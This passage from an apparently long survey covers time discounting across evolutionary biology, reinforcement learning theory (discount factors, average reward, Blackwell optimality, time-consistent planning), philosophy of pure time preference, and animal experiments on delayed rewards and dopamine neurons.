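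Rogers (1994), in *Evolution of time preference by natural selection*, added kinship to the explanation. A benefit that arrives a generation later will often help a child rather than the parent. The child shares only half of the parent's genes, so the parent should value that benefit half as much. If a generation lasts 28.9 years and the population isn't growing, this gives a discount rate of 2.4% a year. Rogers noted that this is close to the long-run interest rate after inflation, and argued that evolution could explain both.

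The model predicts that young adults discount fastest. A woman of 20 should discount a benefit to her survival by 5.9% a year over the next five years, but by only 0.7% a year between the ages of 35 and 40. At 20, she should value a benefit that arrives when she is 40 at 53% of what it would be worth to her immediately. Because these rates depend on her age rather than on the delay, she has no reason to change her mind as the benefit gets closer. Rogers also compared populations with female life expectancies at birth of 20 and 80 years, and found almost the same discounting in both.

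Robson and Szentes's (2008) comment on *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* accepts the general approach but shows that the paper's prediction about interest rates does not follow. Rogers considers a mother who saves something for her newborn daughter to use at the age the mother is now. The saving lasts 20 years if the mother is 20, and 30 years if she is 30. For the benefit to count for half in both cases, the interest rate must be 3.5% for the younger mother and 2.3% for the older one, and a single market rate cannot be both. Robson and Szentes also object that Rogers ignores the chance that the daughter dies before she receives anything. *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference* (Robson, Szentes and Iantchev, 2012) presents a model that includes transfers from parents to children and allows for young people who are too impatient and old people who are too patient.

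### Risks that a whole population shares

Measured discount rates are much higher than these models suggest. Robson and Samuelson cite estimates that annual mortality during human evolution ranged from 1% at age ten to 4% at age sixty, while the population hardly grew. Studies of people today have found discount rates as high as 12 to 20% a year.

Robson and Samuelson base their explanation on the fact that droughts, epidemics and famines strike everyone at once. Suppose a population grows by 2% a year for 35 years, with 2% of its members dying each year, and then a famine kills half of it. Its long-run growth is zero. But the famine takes the same share of every family, so families that had children early keep their lead. The best time to have children therefore depends on the ordinary years, when waiting a year means falling 2% behind a growing population and running a 2% risk of dying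 first. Selection favours a discount rate of about 4%, whereas adding long-run growth to the average death rate, famine included, would give only about 3.4%.

In *Impatience and aggregate risk*, Collins gives a more extreme case, in which a population either doubles or dies out each year. Selection can act only in the histories where the population survives. In those it doubles every year, so a child born a year later counts half as much.

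Shared risks therefore move the discount rate in the right direction, but may not move it far enough. Hunter-gatherer groups studied in modern times often grow by a little over 2% a year. Adding a death rate of 1 to 4% gives a discount rate of roughly 3 to 6%, well short of 12%. Robson and Samuelson also find that the rate can fall at later ages when shared risks affect some ages more than others. As in Rogers's model, this change depends on age, so it does not produce preference reversals.

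### Discounting as an aid to learning

An engineer can choose γ freely and often picks it to help the agent learn, even when later rewards matter just as much. A γ below 1 keeps the total reward finite in an endless task, so the agent can compare policies. It also makes the total easier to estimate. If the reward at each step includes independent random noise of the same size, the variance of the discounted total is 1/(1−γ²) times the variance of a single reward. That is about 5 times at γ = 0.9 and 50 times at γ = 0.99, so the more patient agent needs many more trials to see whether an action helped.

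A lower γ also speeds up the calculation. When an agent repeatedly updates its estimate of each situation's value using its estimate for the next one, each full round of updates reduces the largest possible error to γ times its previous size. Guaranteeing a 90% reduction in error takes 22 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 230 at γ = 0.99.

A lower γ also helps when the agent's model of the world is inaccurate, as Nan Jiang and colleagues argued in 2015. Model error acts much like a hazard. If the model has a 5% chance of going wrong at each step, a prediction ten steps ahead has a 60% chance of still being on track, and one fifty steps ahead has only an 8% chance.

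A recent experiment with an agent that operates computers and phones fits this argument. In *Anticipatory Planning for Multimodal AI Agents*, Liang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict several of its own future actions from text and screenshots before taking the first. They scored each predicted action by how well it matched a recorded example, and discounted the scores with γ = 0.8, so the tenth action had 13% of the weight of the first. Without discounting (γ = 1), the agent did worse on a test of phone tasks and a test of software tool use. It also did worse when they trained it to predict more than ten steps ahead.

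Liang and colleagues think discounting kept the agent from fitting too closely to distant, hard-to-predict steps. But the discount applied to how closely the agent matched an example, not to rewards from the phone or computer it was operating. The result therefore supports discounting as a training aid, but has little bearing on how much an agent should care about later outcomes.

### Counting death twice

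Discounting future rewards by a constant factor has the same effect on an agent's choices as a constant risk of death at each step, so an agent that uses both to represent the same risk counts it twice. Suppose an agent's model already includes a 5% chance of death at each step, and its designer also sets γ to 0.95 to allow for that risk. A reward t steps away then gets a weight of 0.95ᵗ × 0.95ᵗ, or about 0.90ᵗ. The agent values a life with a reward of 1 per step at 10.3, instead of the 20 its designer intended, so it would accept a fatal prize of 15 that it should refuse.

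The objection does not apply when the model leaves out the risk. In Pathworld, the agent trained in a safe simulation, and discounting prepared it for hazards in the test that it had not encountered in training. The objection also does not apply to the part of an evolved discount rate that comes from population growth, since growth is not a risk.

Even when a discount factor correctly replaces a risk missing from the agent's model, it doesn't change when the agent's actions change that risk. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward per step and can give up 10 units once to cut its chance of death from 5% to 2.5% per step. If its model includes death, the agent calculates that this would raise the value of its life from 20 to 40, so it accepts. If its model uses γ = 0.95 instead, the agent counts only the lost reward. It then has no reason to make itself safer, even though it discounts the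 future as much as an agent with a 5% risk of death should.

Robson and Samuelson have a related objection to the accounts of Sozou and of Dasgupta and Maskin, because they prefer to separate what an agent wants from the risks it faces. They accept that evolution may have built ancestral risks into our preferences, so that people discount even a guaranteed reward as though crows might take it, but they first want to see how much of our behaviour can be explained without assuming this.

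### Are natural hazards large enough?

In laboratory tests, animals often behave as though a delay of a few seconds halves the value of a reward. In *Monkeys Are More Patient in a Foraging Task*, Blanchard and Hayden (2015) describe this rate as highly disfavoured in evolutionary models. If value halved every five seconds because the animal might die before getting the reward, its chance of surviving the next minute would be about one in 4,000. The risk of losing the food is a better explanation, since food can vanish much faster than animals die, but few meals disappear that quickly.

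Blanchard and Hayden suspect that the tests measure animals' real time preferences badly. Villmoare, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary origins of temporal discounting*, are readier to treat the behaviour as a real preference, and propose that favouring the short-term reward is often suboptimal. They contrast it with the complex programmes of growth that the same organisms carry out over months or years. Hazards and the need to keep the body in balance might still explain why animals discount at all, but they do not account for rates this steep.

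## Could an agent give all times equal weight, and should it?

An agent with a fixed risk of death at each step can give all times equal weight, because its expected total reward is finite. If an agent may live forever, its total reward may be infinite, so it needs another way to compare plans. Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent should discount future reward once it has allowed for the chance of dying.

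### Infinite totals and endless waiting

Without discounting, a reward of 1 per step forever and a reward of 2 per step forever both add up to infinity, so comparing totals can't show that the second is better. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, faced this problem when he asked how much a nation that lasts forever should save. He assumed that enjoyment has a ceiling, which he called Bliss, and compared plans by their total shortfall from it. If the ceiling is 8 units a year, a plan that gives 5 a year for ten years and 8 a year from then on falls short by 30. A plan that stays at 5 falls short by an infinite amount, so the first plan is better.

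An agent that lives forever and gives all times equal weight may have no best plan. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, describes an agent that can collect a single prize, worth (k−1)/k if collected at step k. The prize is worth 1/2 at step 2, 2/3 at step 3 and almost 1 much later. An agent with a lifetime of m steps should wait until step m. An immortal agent that doesn't discount can always do better by waiting one more step, so it never collects the prize.

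If the prize at step k is 1 − 1/k, an agent with any discount factor γ below 1 eventually stops waiting and collects it. Waiting one more step multiplies the prize by k²/(k²−1) and its weight by γ, so the agent stops at the first step where 1 − 1/k² is greater than γ. With γ = 0.9 it collects 3/4 at step 4, and with γ = 0.999 it collects 31/32 at step 32.

An agent that looks a fixed number of steps ahead can still postpone a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, consider an agent that counts the present reward and the next one equally and ignores the rest. Offered a reward of 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, it waits. It then sees 3/4 one step ahead and waits again, and so on forever. At every step the agent has a best plan, which is to collect the reward at the next step, but it never carries the plan out. Many game-playing programs look a fixed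 number of moves ahead, but Lattimore and Hutter think this rarely causes them serious trouble because few games reward postponement in this way.

### Average reward per step

An immortal agent can instead maximise its long-run average reward, which is the limit of (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ)/m as m grows. Such an agent refuses any prize that would kill it, as long as its average reward while alive is positive. If it receives 1 per step and refuses a prize of 20, its average is 1. If it takes the prize and dies, its average after m steps is 20/m, which shrinks to zero. The average also shrinks to zero if the prize is a million, or if the agent receives a bonus for a limited time before death. If its average reward while alive is negative, the agent prefers to die even without a prize.

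Dividing by m also shrinks any finite loss to zero as m grows. An agent that loses 1,000 at each of its first million steps and then earns 1 per step forever has the same average as one that earns 1 from the start. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lists this among the reasons to prefer discounting. In Hutter's waiting problem, the agent is indifferent to whether it ever collects the prize.

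Average reward is no use to an agent with a fixed, inescapable risk of death. The agent will eventually die whatever it does, so every policy has an average of zero. The undiscounted total works better here.

For some reward sequences the average never settles. Hutter gives the example of an agent that receives 1 for one step, 0 for two steps, 1 for four, 0 for eight and so on, with the run length doubling each time. Its average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3.

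### Blackwell optimality

A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is the best policy for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. When life pays 1 per step, this standard rules out taking a fatal prize, as the average does, because a high enough γ makes the rest of life worth more than any given prize. It also counts finite losses, which the average ignores. If two policies are identical except that one loses 1,000 at the start, that one is worse at every γ. A Blackwell-optimal policy also has the best possible average, but *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) notes that a policy with the best average need not be Blackwell optimal.

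*Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) proves that every problem with finitely many situations and actions has a threshold below 1, called the Blackwell discount factor. Any policy that is best for a γ above this threshold is Blackwell optimal, so an engineer can use an ordinary discounting algorithm with a high enough γ. But no single γ is high enough for every problem, because the threshold for the fatal prize rises with the size of the prize.

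A γ extremely close to 1 can also fail in practice. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) warns that, with limited numerical precision, the algorithm may only maximise the average. For example, if γ is so high that a life is worth a trillion, a calculation that keeps nine significant digits rounds away a loss of 100. The paper recommends a γ above the threshold but not too close to 1.

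Blackwell optimality does not solve the waiting problem, which has infinitely many situations because the prize keeps changing. The best time step at which to collect the prize is about 1/√(1−γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Therefore no single policy is best for all discount factors close to 1, and the agent still has to choose a particular γ.

### Which agents keep to their plans?

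Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked when a person who keeps reconsidering a plan will stick to it. The person will do so only if the relative weight of any two dates stays the same as they approach. For example, someone who decides in 1956 how to divide spending between 1957 and 1958 will keep to that division in 1957 only if the relative importance of the two years hasn't changed.

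Ramsey had already noticed the problem. If every generation discounted the next fifty years at a high rate and later years at a lower one, people in 1928 would compare the years 2000 and 2050 at the lower rate, but people in 2000 would use the higher rate and might undo their predecessors' plan.

Lattimore and Hutter allow the weights to depend on the agent's age as well. Let d(k, t) be the weight that an agent at step k gives to a reward at step t. They prove that the agent always keeps to its plans if and only if, for each k, there is a number αₖ such that

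d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for every t ≥ k

To keep its preferences consistent over time, the agent can scale all its remaining weights up or down together, but it can't change their ratios. If the ratio between the weights on two dates changed, someone could offer a reward at each date, sized so that the agent preferred one at first and the other later. When the weights depend only on the delay, only exponential discounting keeps the ratios fixed, as Strotz found.

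| Weight on a reward at step t, seen from step k | Keeps to its plans? | How far ahead the agent looks |
|---|---|---|
| γᵗ⁻ᵏ | Yes | Always equally far |
| 1 until a fixed final step, then 0 | Yes | Less far as the end approaches |
| 1 for the next H steps, then 0 | No, if H is at least 2 | Always equally far |
| 1/(1 + (t−k)) | No | No finite effective horizon |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | Yes | Further as it ages |

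In the last row, each date keeps the same weight, so the ratio between any two weights never changes. At step 10, half of the remaining weight lies in the next 10 steps, and at step 100, half lies in the next 100. Hutter compares this to people, who he thinks seldom plan further ahead than the number of years they have already lived.

This agent becomes harder to tempt with age. If it earns 1 per step, the rest of its life at step k is worth k+1 times an immediate reward of 1. It therefore accepts a fatal prize of 20 before step 19 and refuses it after. However, these weights fall too slowly to be covered by some theoretical results. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), which studies agents for very general environments, extends its results to time-consistent weights that fall faster than a geometric sequence, and these weights fall more slowly than that.

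Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the value an agent loses by changing its plans, measured by its original weights, is at most roughly the total change in its weights from step to step. Rounding errors in an exponential discount function therefore can't cause behaviour as bad as endless waiting.

### An agent that foresees its own reversals

An inconsistent agent makes a planning mistake if it assumes it will later follow its present plan. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) traces the inconsistency to this wrong prediction. Strotz describes two things a person can do after recognising the problem.

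One strategy is precommitment, which means removing a later option or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz mentions savings plans with poor returns, and says he had his own salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, though he could have earned interest on the money. He thinks people don't precommit more often because their tastes and opportunities may change, so it is valuable to keep options open.

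The other is consistent planning, in which the person chooses the best plan among those they will actually follow. Lattimore and Hutter treat this as a game in which the agent at each step is a separate player. In their example, the agent can take a reward of 4 now, or take 1 now and choose again at the second step. It can then take 3, or take 1 followed by 3 at the third step. The first player gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, so the immediate 4 is worth 8, while the two later paths are worth 5 and 9. It prefers the path worth 9, but the second player gives the second and third steps weights of 3 and 1, so it values the single 3 at 9 and the other option at 6. The first player can foresee that the second will choose the single 3, so it should take the 4.

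Foresight also helps the agent that looks only two steps ahead in the waiting problem. If it expects to collect the prize at even steps and wait at odd ones, it waits at step 1 because it will collect 2/3 at step 2, and it collects at step 2 because it would otherwise wait again at step 3. This plan is self-supporting, since an agent that expects to follow it has reason to do so. But a plan to collect at odd steps is also self-supporting, and under it the agent takes 1/2 at step 1. Lattimore and Hutter prove that at least one self-supporting plan exists under fairly general conditions. There may be several with different values, which they consider another reason to use consistent weights from the start.

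### The case against pure time preference

An exponential agent with γ = 0.1 keeps to its plans as consistently as one that gives all times equal weight, so consistency does not settle how much an agent should discount. Philosophers ask whether it is rational to have a pure time preference, which means caring less about an outcome only because it is later.

Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, considered it self-evident that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now", but he allowed people to prefer a present good because it is more certain. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination.

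In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a person who doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. Podgorski's *Rationality and Time Bias* uses a simpler case, in which Garfield hates pain on Mondays and would rather have an operation without anaesthetic on Tuesday than the same operation with anaesthetic on Monday. Pain feels the same to him on both days. If his preference is irrational because the day makes no difference to the pain, then the mere nearness of a pain seems an equally poor reason to care about it more.

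Greene and Sullivan (2015) argue in *Against Time Bias* that anyone who rejects bias toward the near future should be neutral about time altogether. Most people also prefer their pains to be in the past and their pleasures in the future, and few philosophers object to that. Greene and Sullivan think it is untenable to accept this preference while rejecting bias toward the near future.

The philosopher Craig Callender objects that pure time preferences don't exist in real life, because delay always brings ageing and other changes. Greene, in *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, replies that a bad reason is still bad when a person also has good ones. Someone who chooses a fish and chip shop both because it is cheap and because it is likely to cause food poisoning still has one irrational reason. This seems right, although it doesn't tell us how often nearness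 itself influences people. Greene suggests that sensitivity to nearness may have evolved as a rough guide to probability. If so, a person who also allows for risk may count that risk twice.

Greene also thinks exponential discounting is a poor compromise. If different people may discount at different rates, it is hard to see why one person must always use the same rate. In *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, Callender (2023) tries to justify the constant rate with premises suggested by neutrality about time. Greene had already objected to an earlier argument of this kind, comparing it to defending a flat tax with an anarchist's case against all taxes.

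### Replies in defence of discounting

One defence of discounting is that what a person wants now should decide what they do. Strotz thought it irrational to follow yesterday's plan merely because it was best yesterday, and suggested that people who find all discounting foolish had been very strongly trained as children. On this view, someone who chooses one biscuit today over two tomorrow gets less pleasure in total but gets what they want. Greene answers that such a person prefers a worse life by their own standards, for an arbitrary reason. The disagreement depends on whether we can criticise what a person wants, or only inconsistencies among their wants.

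Present desires also conflict with later ones, which will have the same authority when the agent comes to have them. Strotz compared a person over time to a series of brothers who each control the family estate for a year, and he could not say whose wishes should count.

Another defence of discounting is that a person's ties to their later self weaken over time. Someone may share few memories and intentions with the person they will be in forty years, so there will be "less of you around" to enjoy a benefit that arrives then. Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers this the best justification for discounting but argues that its standard version leaves a person open to exploitation. That version counts both direct psychological connections and the continuity created by chains of them.

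Such a mixture can make a person's preferences reverse as time passes. Suppose half of a person's concern for their later self never fades, while the other half shrinks by 50% with each year of delay. A benefit one year away then has 75% of its full weight, so the person prefers 80 now to 100 in a year. Benefits ten and eleven years away both have about 50%, so the person prefers 100 in eleven years to 80 in ten. A trader could charge a small fee to swap the 80 for the 100 in advance, and another to swap back when the 80 is due.

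Equal weights can also require people alive today to save a great deal. Ramsey's rule is that the amount saved, multiplied by the value of an extra pound spent, should equal the gap between present enjoyment and Bliss, the highest possible enjoyment. He illustrated it with a family that has £500 a year. If the family spends £200, it gets 3 units of enjoyment out of a possible 8, and spending another pound would add about 1/60 of a unit. It should therefore save the other £300, since 300/60 = 5, which is the gap between 3 and 8. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest.

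Strotz added that equal weights become meaningless when endless generations must share a limited stock. Suppose each generation's enjoyment is the square root of what it consumes. Dividing a stock of 100 equally among 100 generations gives total enjoyment of 100, and dividing it among 10,000 gives 1,000. The total keeps rising as more generations share the stock, but dividing it equally among all of them leaves each with nothing.

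Podgorski finds serious weaknesses in most of the arguments on both sides. Greene's only reservation about neutrality comes from the economist Tjalling Koopmans's "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge", which resembles Hutter's waiting problem. To avoid it, Greene might allow a very slight preference for earlier rewards, but only for someone who lives forever. A mortal agent that gives all times equal weight doesn't need this exception. With a 5% risk of dying at each step, it collects Hutter's prize at step 5, when the prize is worth 4/5.

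## How do animals weigh delayed rewards?

Animals that discount steeply in laboratory tests can look far more patient when they forage, and some apes and birds prepare for needs hours away. Part of the difference seems to come from the usual test, because animals tend to underestimate the wait it includes after each reward. Recordings from mice suggest that a single brain uses many discount rates at once.

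### Smaller-sooner or larger-later

In the standard test, an animal chooses between a small reward soon and a larger one later. In *The Evolution of Cognitive Control in Lemurs*, for example, a lemur could take a sixteenth of a grape immediately or wait 15 or 30 seconds for half a grape. The experimenters first checked that the lemur could tell the two amounts apart and preferred the larger one when there was no wait.

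Such a test shows which reward an animal prefers, but not by how much. In 1987 the psychologist James Mazur published a way to measure this. A pigeon could peck one key for 2 seconds of access to grain after a fixed delay, or another key for 6 seconds of access after a delay that Mazur adjusted. He lengthened the adjustable delay if the pigeon kept choosing the larger reward and shortened it if the pigeon kept choosing the smaller one. Eventually the delay settled where the pigeon chose both keys about equally often, so the two rewards were worth the same to it.

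This method can also distinguish the two kinds of discounting. An exponential discounter will always accept the same extra delay for the larger reward, however long the fixed delay is. For a hyperbolic discounter with steepness k, the values 2/(1+kd) and 6/(1+kD) are equal when

D = 3d + 2/k

where d is the fixed delay and D is the adjusted one. If k is 1 per second, the pigeon will wait 5 seconds for the larger reward when the smaller one takes 1 second, and 32 seconds when the smaller one takes 10. The extra delay grows from 4 seconds to 22. Mazur's pigeons showed a growing gap of this kind. Other animals do not always fit the hyperbola, however. In *Ventral striatum supports Methylphenidate therapeutic effects on impulsive choices*, an exponential curve described the choices of three monkeys better in 85% of cases.

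The curve is usually steep, whatever its shape. *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* reports that a reward typically loses half its value in 1 to 5 seconds, in animals as different as apes, pigeons, rats and guppies. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* (Carter, Pedersen and McCullough, 2015) describes three experiments in which the later reward contained three times as much food. Rats chose it only 20% of the time and pigeons only 3%. In one of these experiments, the pigeons got about 35% of the food they could have had. A few animals discount more slowly, and Blanchard and Hayden mention apes that discount over minutes instead of seconds.

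### The wait after the reward

An animal can get more food overall by taking a smaller, quicker reward if this lets it start the next trial sooner. Experimenters usually rule this out by adding a wait after the smaller reward, so that every trial lasts equally long. The animal then gets more food by choosing the larger reward, but it can only know this if it understands the added wait.

Suppose a monkey can have 100 drops of juice after 1 second or 150 drops after 4 seconds, and each trial lasts 7 seconds. The larger reward yields about 21 drops per second and the smaller one about 14. If the monkey correctly counts the wait before the juice but thinks that only 1 second passes after it, it will estimate 100/2 = 50 drops per second for the smaller reward and 150/5 = 30 for the larger one. It will then choose the smaller reward, even though it is trying to get as much juice as possible and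 does not discount delayed rewards.

An animal that makes this mistake looks just like a hyperbolic discounter. If it thinks that b seconds follow each reward, it estimates that a reward r after a delay D will bring in

r/(b + D) = (r/b) · 1/(1 + D/b)

The factor r/b does not depend on the delay, and the rest is the hyperbolic formula with k = 1/b. Namboodiri, Mihalas and Shuler (2014), in *Rationalizing Decision-Making*, credit behavioural ecologists with suggesting that maximising intake might explain the hyperbola. The four monkeys that Blanchard and Hayden tested in 2015 had k values between 0.38 and 0.77 per second. Monkeys that maximised their intake would make the same choices if they counted the wait after each reward as only 1.3 to 2.6 seconds, when it actually averaged about 4.

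Hayden (2016), in *Time discounting and time preference in animals*, argues that very little evidence supports the common assumption that an animal choosing the sooner reward lacks self-control. He argues that in most experiments the animal may discount weakly or not at all, but fail to learn about the wait that follows the reward. He adds that the hyperbolic discounting curves of humans and animals may resemble each other by coincidence, in which case animals would be a poor guide to human impatience.

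Experiments with monkeys support the idea that animals underestimate the wait after a reward. *Rational inattention and tonic dopamine* describes a 2013 study in which Blanchard and colleagues varied this wait from 0 to 10 seconds, but kept it the same whichever reward a monkey chose. The monkeys' choices fitted a model in which they maximised their intake but underestimated the wait. One possible reason is that animals track time more precisely while the outcome still depends on what they do. Monkeys discounted less steeply when experimenters made the wait easier to notice, either by showing them how long it would last or by giving them a small reward at the end of it.

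Animals probably do not ignore the wait after a reward completely, though. If they did, they would choose whichever reward was largest relative to the delay before it, so they would always choose a reward with no delay, however small. As Namboodiri and colleagues point out, this would make k infinite, but the values measured in experiments are finite.

### A short-sighted rule that works in the wild

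A wild animal may lose little by ignoring what happens after a reward. In 2001 the biologists Stephens and Anderson used blue jays to compare the standard test with a more natural choice. The natural version used the same amounts and times, but the jay always received the small reward first. It could then stay for a second helping or leave and start again, much as a bird decides whether to keep searching the same patch of grass.

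Suppose the small reward is 1 unit of food after 5 seconds, the large one is 2 units after 60 seconds, and there are 90 seconds between trials. Consider a simple rule that looks only at the next reward and divides its size by the time until it arrives:

| Food per minute | Small reward only | Large reward |
|---|---|---|
| By the simple rule, standard test | **12** | 2 |
| By the simple rule, natural version | 0.63 | **1.09** |
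| Over the whole trial, either version | 0.63 | **0.80** |

In the standard test, the rule favours the small reward because it leaves out the 90 seconds that pass before the jay chooses. In the natural version, a jay that leaves must wait those 90 seconds before its next food, so the rule includes them. The choice is then between 1 unit after 95 seconds and 1 more unit after 55, and the jay stays.

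The rule matches the best long-run choice because the extra helping raises the trial's average exactly when it arrives at a faster rate than the small reward, and the rule checks for that faster rate. Bourgeois-Gironde (2012), in *Optimal Short-Sighted Rules*, accordingly describes the jays' rules as short-sighted but beneficial in the long run.

The jays did choose better in the natural version. Stephens and Anderson proposed that animals evolved to consider only the time until the next reward because this rule works well for the choices they usually face. Later experiments, reviewed by Carter and colleagues, showed that jays do not follow the rule strictly, though they again chose better in the natural version. Starlings also make short-sighted choices in the standard test but nearly optimal ones when foraging.

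Unnatural tests don't fully explain why animals choose immediate rewards. *Measuring self-control in a wild songbird using a spatial discounting task* describes an experiment in which wild toutouwai, a New Zealand robin, could take nearby food or travel further for better food. Some birds travelled, but others kept taking the nearer food throughout the experiment. This may be a good strategy for a small bird that burns energy quickly and hunts moving prey.

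### When to leave a bush

Biologists often study foraging as a question of when to leave one food source for another. Suppose a bush gives a bird 10 berries in the first minute, then 8, 6, 4 and 2, and the next full bush is two minutes away. If the bird leaves after three minutes, it gets 24 berries every five minutes, or 4.8 a minute. A fourth minute would add only 4 berries and lower the average to 4.67, so the bird should leave. If the next bush were five minutes away, it should stay for the fourth minute. Under this rule, known as the marginal value theorem, an animal should leave when staying brings in less than its long-run average.

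An animal that discounts delayed food stays too long at a bush, because the remaining berries are available now and the next bush takes time to reach. A bird that halved the value of food with every minute of delay would stay for the fourth minute even if the next bush were only two minutes away.

Blanchard and Hayden used this prediction to test whether the k from a standard test describes an animal's real time preferences. Four rhesus monkeys alternated between the standard test and a computerised foraging task. Each time a monkey stayed in a "patch", it waited 0.6 seconds for a drink, and each drink was smaller than the last. If it left, it got no drink and waited 4.8, 8 or 12.8 seconds, depending on the day, for a full patch.

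In the standard test, a drink lost half its value to the monkeys in 1.3 to 2.6 seconds. Monkeys that discounted this steeply should have stayed in each patch far too long. All four left much earlier, close to the point that maximised their intake. Blanchard and Hayden excluded visits with extreme results, which probably came from monkeys leaving a patch by accident. In the remaining visits, three of the four monkeys stayed slightly too long. A monkey's impatience in the standard test on a given day did not predict how long it overstayed that day.

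Blanchard and Hayden think the foraging task measures time preference better than the standard test does, because it resembles problems that monkeys evolved to solve and because monkeys seem to misunderstand the standard test's timing. They also point out that the monkeys' foraging closely matched the theoretical optimum, but this argument is weaker than the others because it assumes that the monkeys' true preferences are close to optimal.

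### Rats that overstayed

Kane, Bornstein and colleagues (2019) reached a different conclusion in *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks*. Eight rats could press a lever for sugar water, getting less with each press, or poke their noses into a hole to move on to a full patch. They sensibly stayed longer when a patch was richer or the next one was further away, but in three experiments they overstayed by an average of two to four presses.

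To find out why, Kane and colleagues doubled every reward and every delay, which leaves the best time to leave unchanged. The rats stayed about two presses longer. In another experiment, each press took 15 seconds in total, but the rats sometimes had to wait 3 of those seconds before the reward instead of after it. They left about two presses earlier when they had to wait for the reward, even though this made no difference to how much they could get. They showed the same bias in a standard choice test.

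A further experiment tested whether eight other rats noticed the wait after a reward. When the wait lasted 12 seconds instead of 3, the rats left patches earlier, as they should. The difference in how much they overstayed was small and not statistically significant, whereas they should have overstayed by more with the longer wait if they had undercounted it. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which treats immediate rewards separately from later ones, fitted the results best. For some rats, a discount curve estimated from foraging predicted their choices in the standard test as well as a curve estimated from those choices did.

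The monkey and rat results therefore conflict on whether one discount curve can explain both foraging and the standard test. Kane and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts failed because researchers used curves that were too simple and considered only one trial at a time. This may partly explain the monkeys' results. Blanchard and Hayden included future rewards when predicting how long the monkeys should stay, but they used a hyperbola with a single k, estimated from separate choices.

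The studies also had conflicting results on the wait after the reward. The rats had days to get used to a wait that never changed, whereas in the standard test it varies from trial to trial and is harder to learn. But this cannot fully explain the difference, because monkeys undercounted the wait even when it was fixed. The species and delays also differed, with rats spending at least 5 seconds on each press and monkeys waiting only 0.6 seconds for each drink.

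Neither study supports treating the k from a standard test as a fixed trait that predicts what an animal will do elsewhere. But the rats and most of the monkeys did stay too long, as discounters would, so they were not indifferent to time. *Biases in preferences for sequences of outcomes in monkeys* reports another result that is hard to explain with a single discount curve. Monkeys preferred series of rewards that increased over time, which a discounter would do only if it valued later rewards more than earlier ones. Yet the same monkeys discounted later rewards in the standard test.

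### Waiting for minutes and preparing for tomorrow

Some animals wait much longer than the steep curves predict. In *Waiting for a better possibility*, Eurasian jays could eat their second-favourite food immediately or wait for their favourite. The longest delays they accepted ranged from 20 to 320 seconds and averaged 72. An animal with a k of 0.5 per second would treat food 72 seconds away as worth 1/37 of the same food now. Alexandra Schnell and colleagues reported in 2021 that cuttlefish waited for a live shrimp while less appealing food was within reach, with maximum waits of 50 to 130 seconds.

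These tests measure something slightly different from the standard one, because the animal has to keep waiting, not just choose once. Blanchard and Hayden cite a study in which monkeys' choices in the standard test were only weakly related to how long they let food pile up before reaching for it.

Other experiments used delays of hours instead of minutes. In 2006 Nicholas Mulcahy and Josep Call reported that bonobos and orangutans took a suitable tool away and brought it back up to 14 hours later to get food. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath found that ravens chose a tool they could use up to 17 hours later over a small treat they could eat immediately.

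In a 2007 study by Caroline Raby and colleagues, western scrub-jays spent alternate mornings in two rooms, one with breakfast and one without. When the researchers unexpectedly gave them storable food in the evening, the birds hid more of it in the room without breakfast. In a second experiment, each room provided a different food for breakfast, and the birds tended to store in each room the food it usually lacked.

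The biologist Johan Lind argued in 2018 that simple associative learning could produce the results with apes and ravens. During training, the animals learn that a tool leads to food, so the tool itself becomes valuable to them. They may later choose it over a small treat for that reason, without imagining using it later. In Lind's simulations, associative learners made choices much like those of the real animals.

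This explanation fits the scrub-jays less easily. They had not been able to store food in the rooms before the test, so they could not have learned that storing it in a particular room was useful. But a bird with an inherited tendency to spread each kind of food around would behave similarly in the second experiment. An animal can therefore prepare for tomorrow because of an inherited habit or a learned association, even if it discounts steeply whenever it chooses between two rewards.

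### Dopamine neurons with different discount rates

Dopamine neurons, a group of cells deep in the brain, seem to work much like a reinforcement learning algorithm. They fire more when a situation turns out better than the animal expected and less when it turns out worse. In the algorithm, this difference is

error = r + γ·V(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward and V is the total discounted reward the agent expects from a situation. If a smell tells a mouse that water will arrive in t seconds, the neuron's response to the smell should be roughly proportional to γᵗ. By varying t, researchers can estimate the discount factor γ of a single neuron.

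In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) estimated how steeply individual neurons in eight mice discounted delayed rewards. Four smells predicted water after delays ranging from 0.6 to 9.4 seconds. The 50 neurons they analysed had an average discount factor (γ) of 0.56 per second, at which a reward loses half its value in about 1.2 seconds. The standard deviation was 0.21. A neuron one standard deviation above the average should respond to a delay of 3.75 seconds about 44% as strongly as to a delay of 0.6 seconds, compared with 4% for a neuron one standard deviation below.

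Differences in discount factor between neurons could help a mouse tell a small reward that comes soon from a large one that comes later. With a single discount factor, the two can have the same value. But if one neuron has a γ of 0.9 and another has a γ of 0.5, the ratio between their responses is 1.8 for a delay of one second and 3.24 for two, whatever the size of the reward. Masset and colleagues worked out when a mouse expected its water from the neurons' combined responses.

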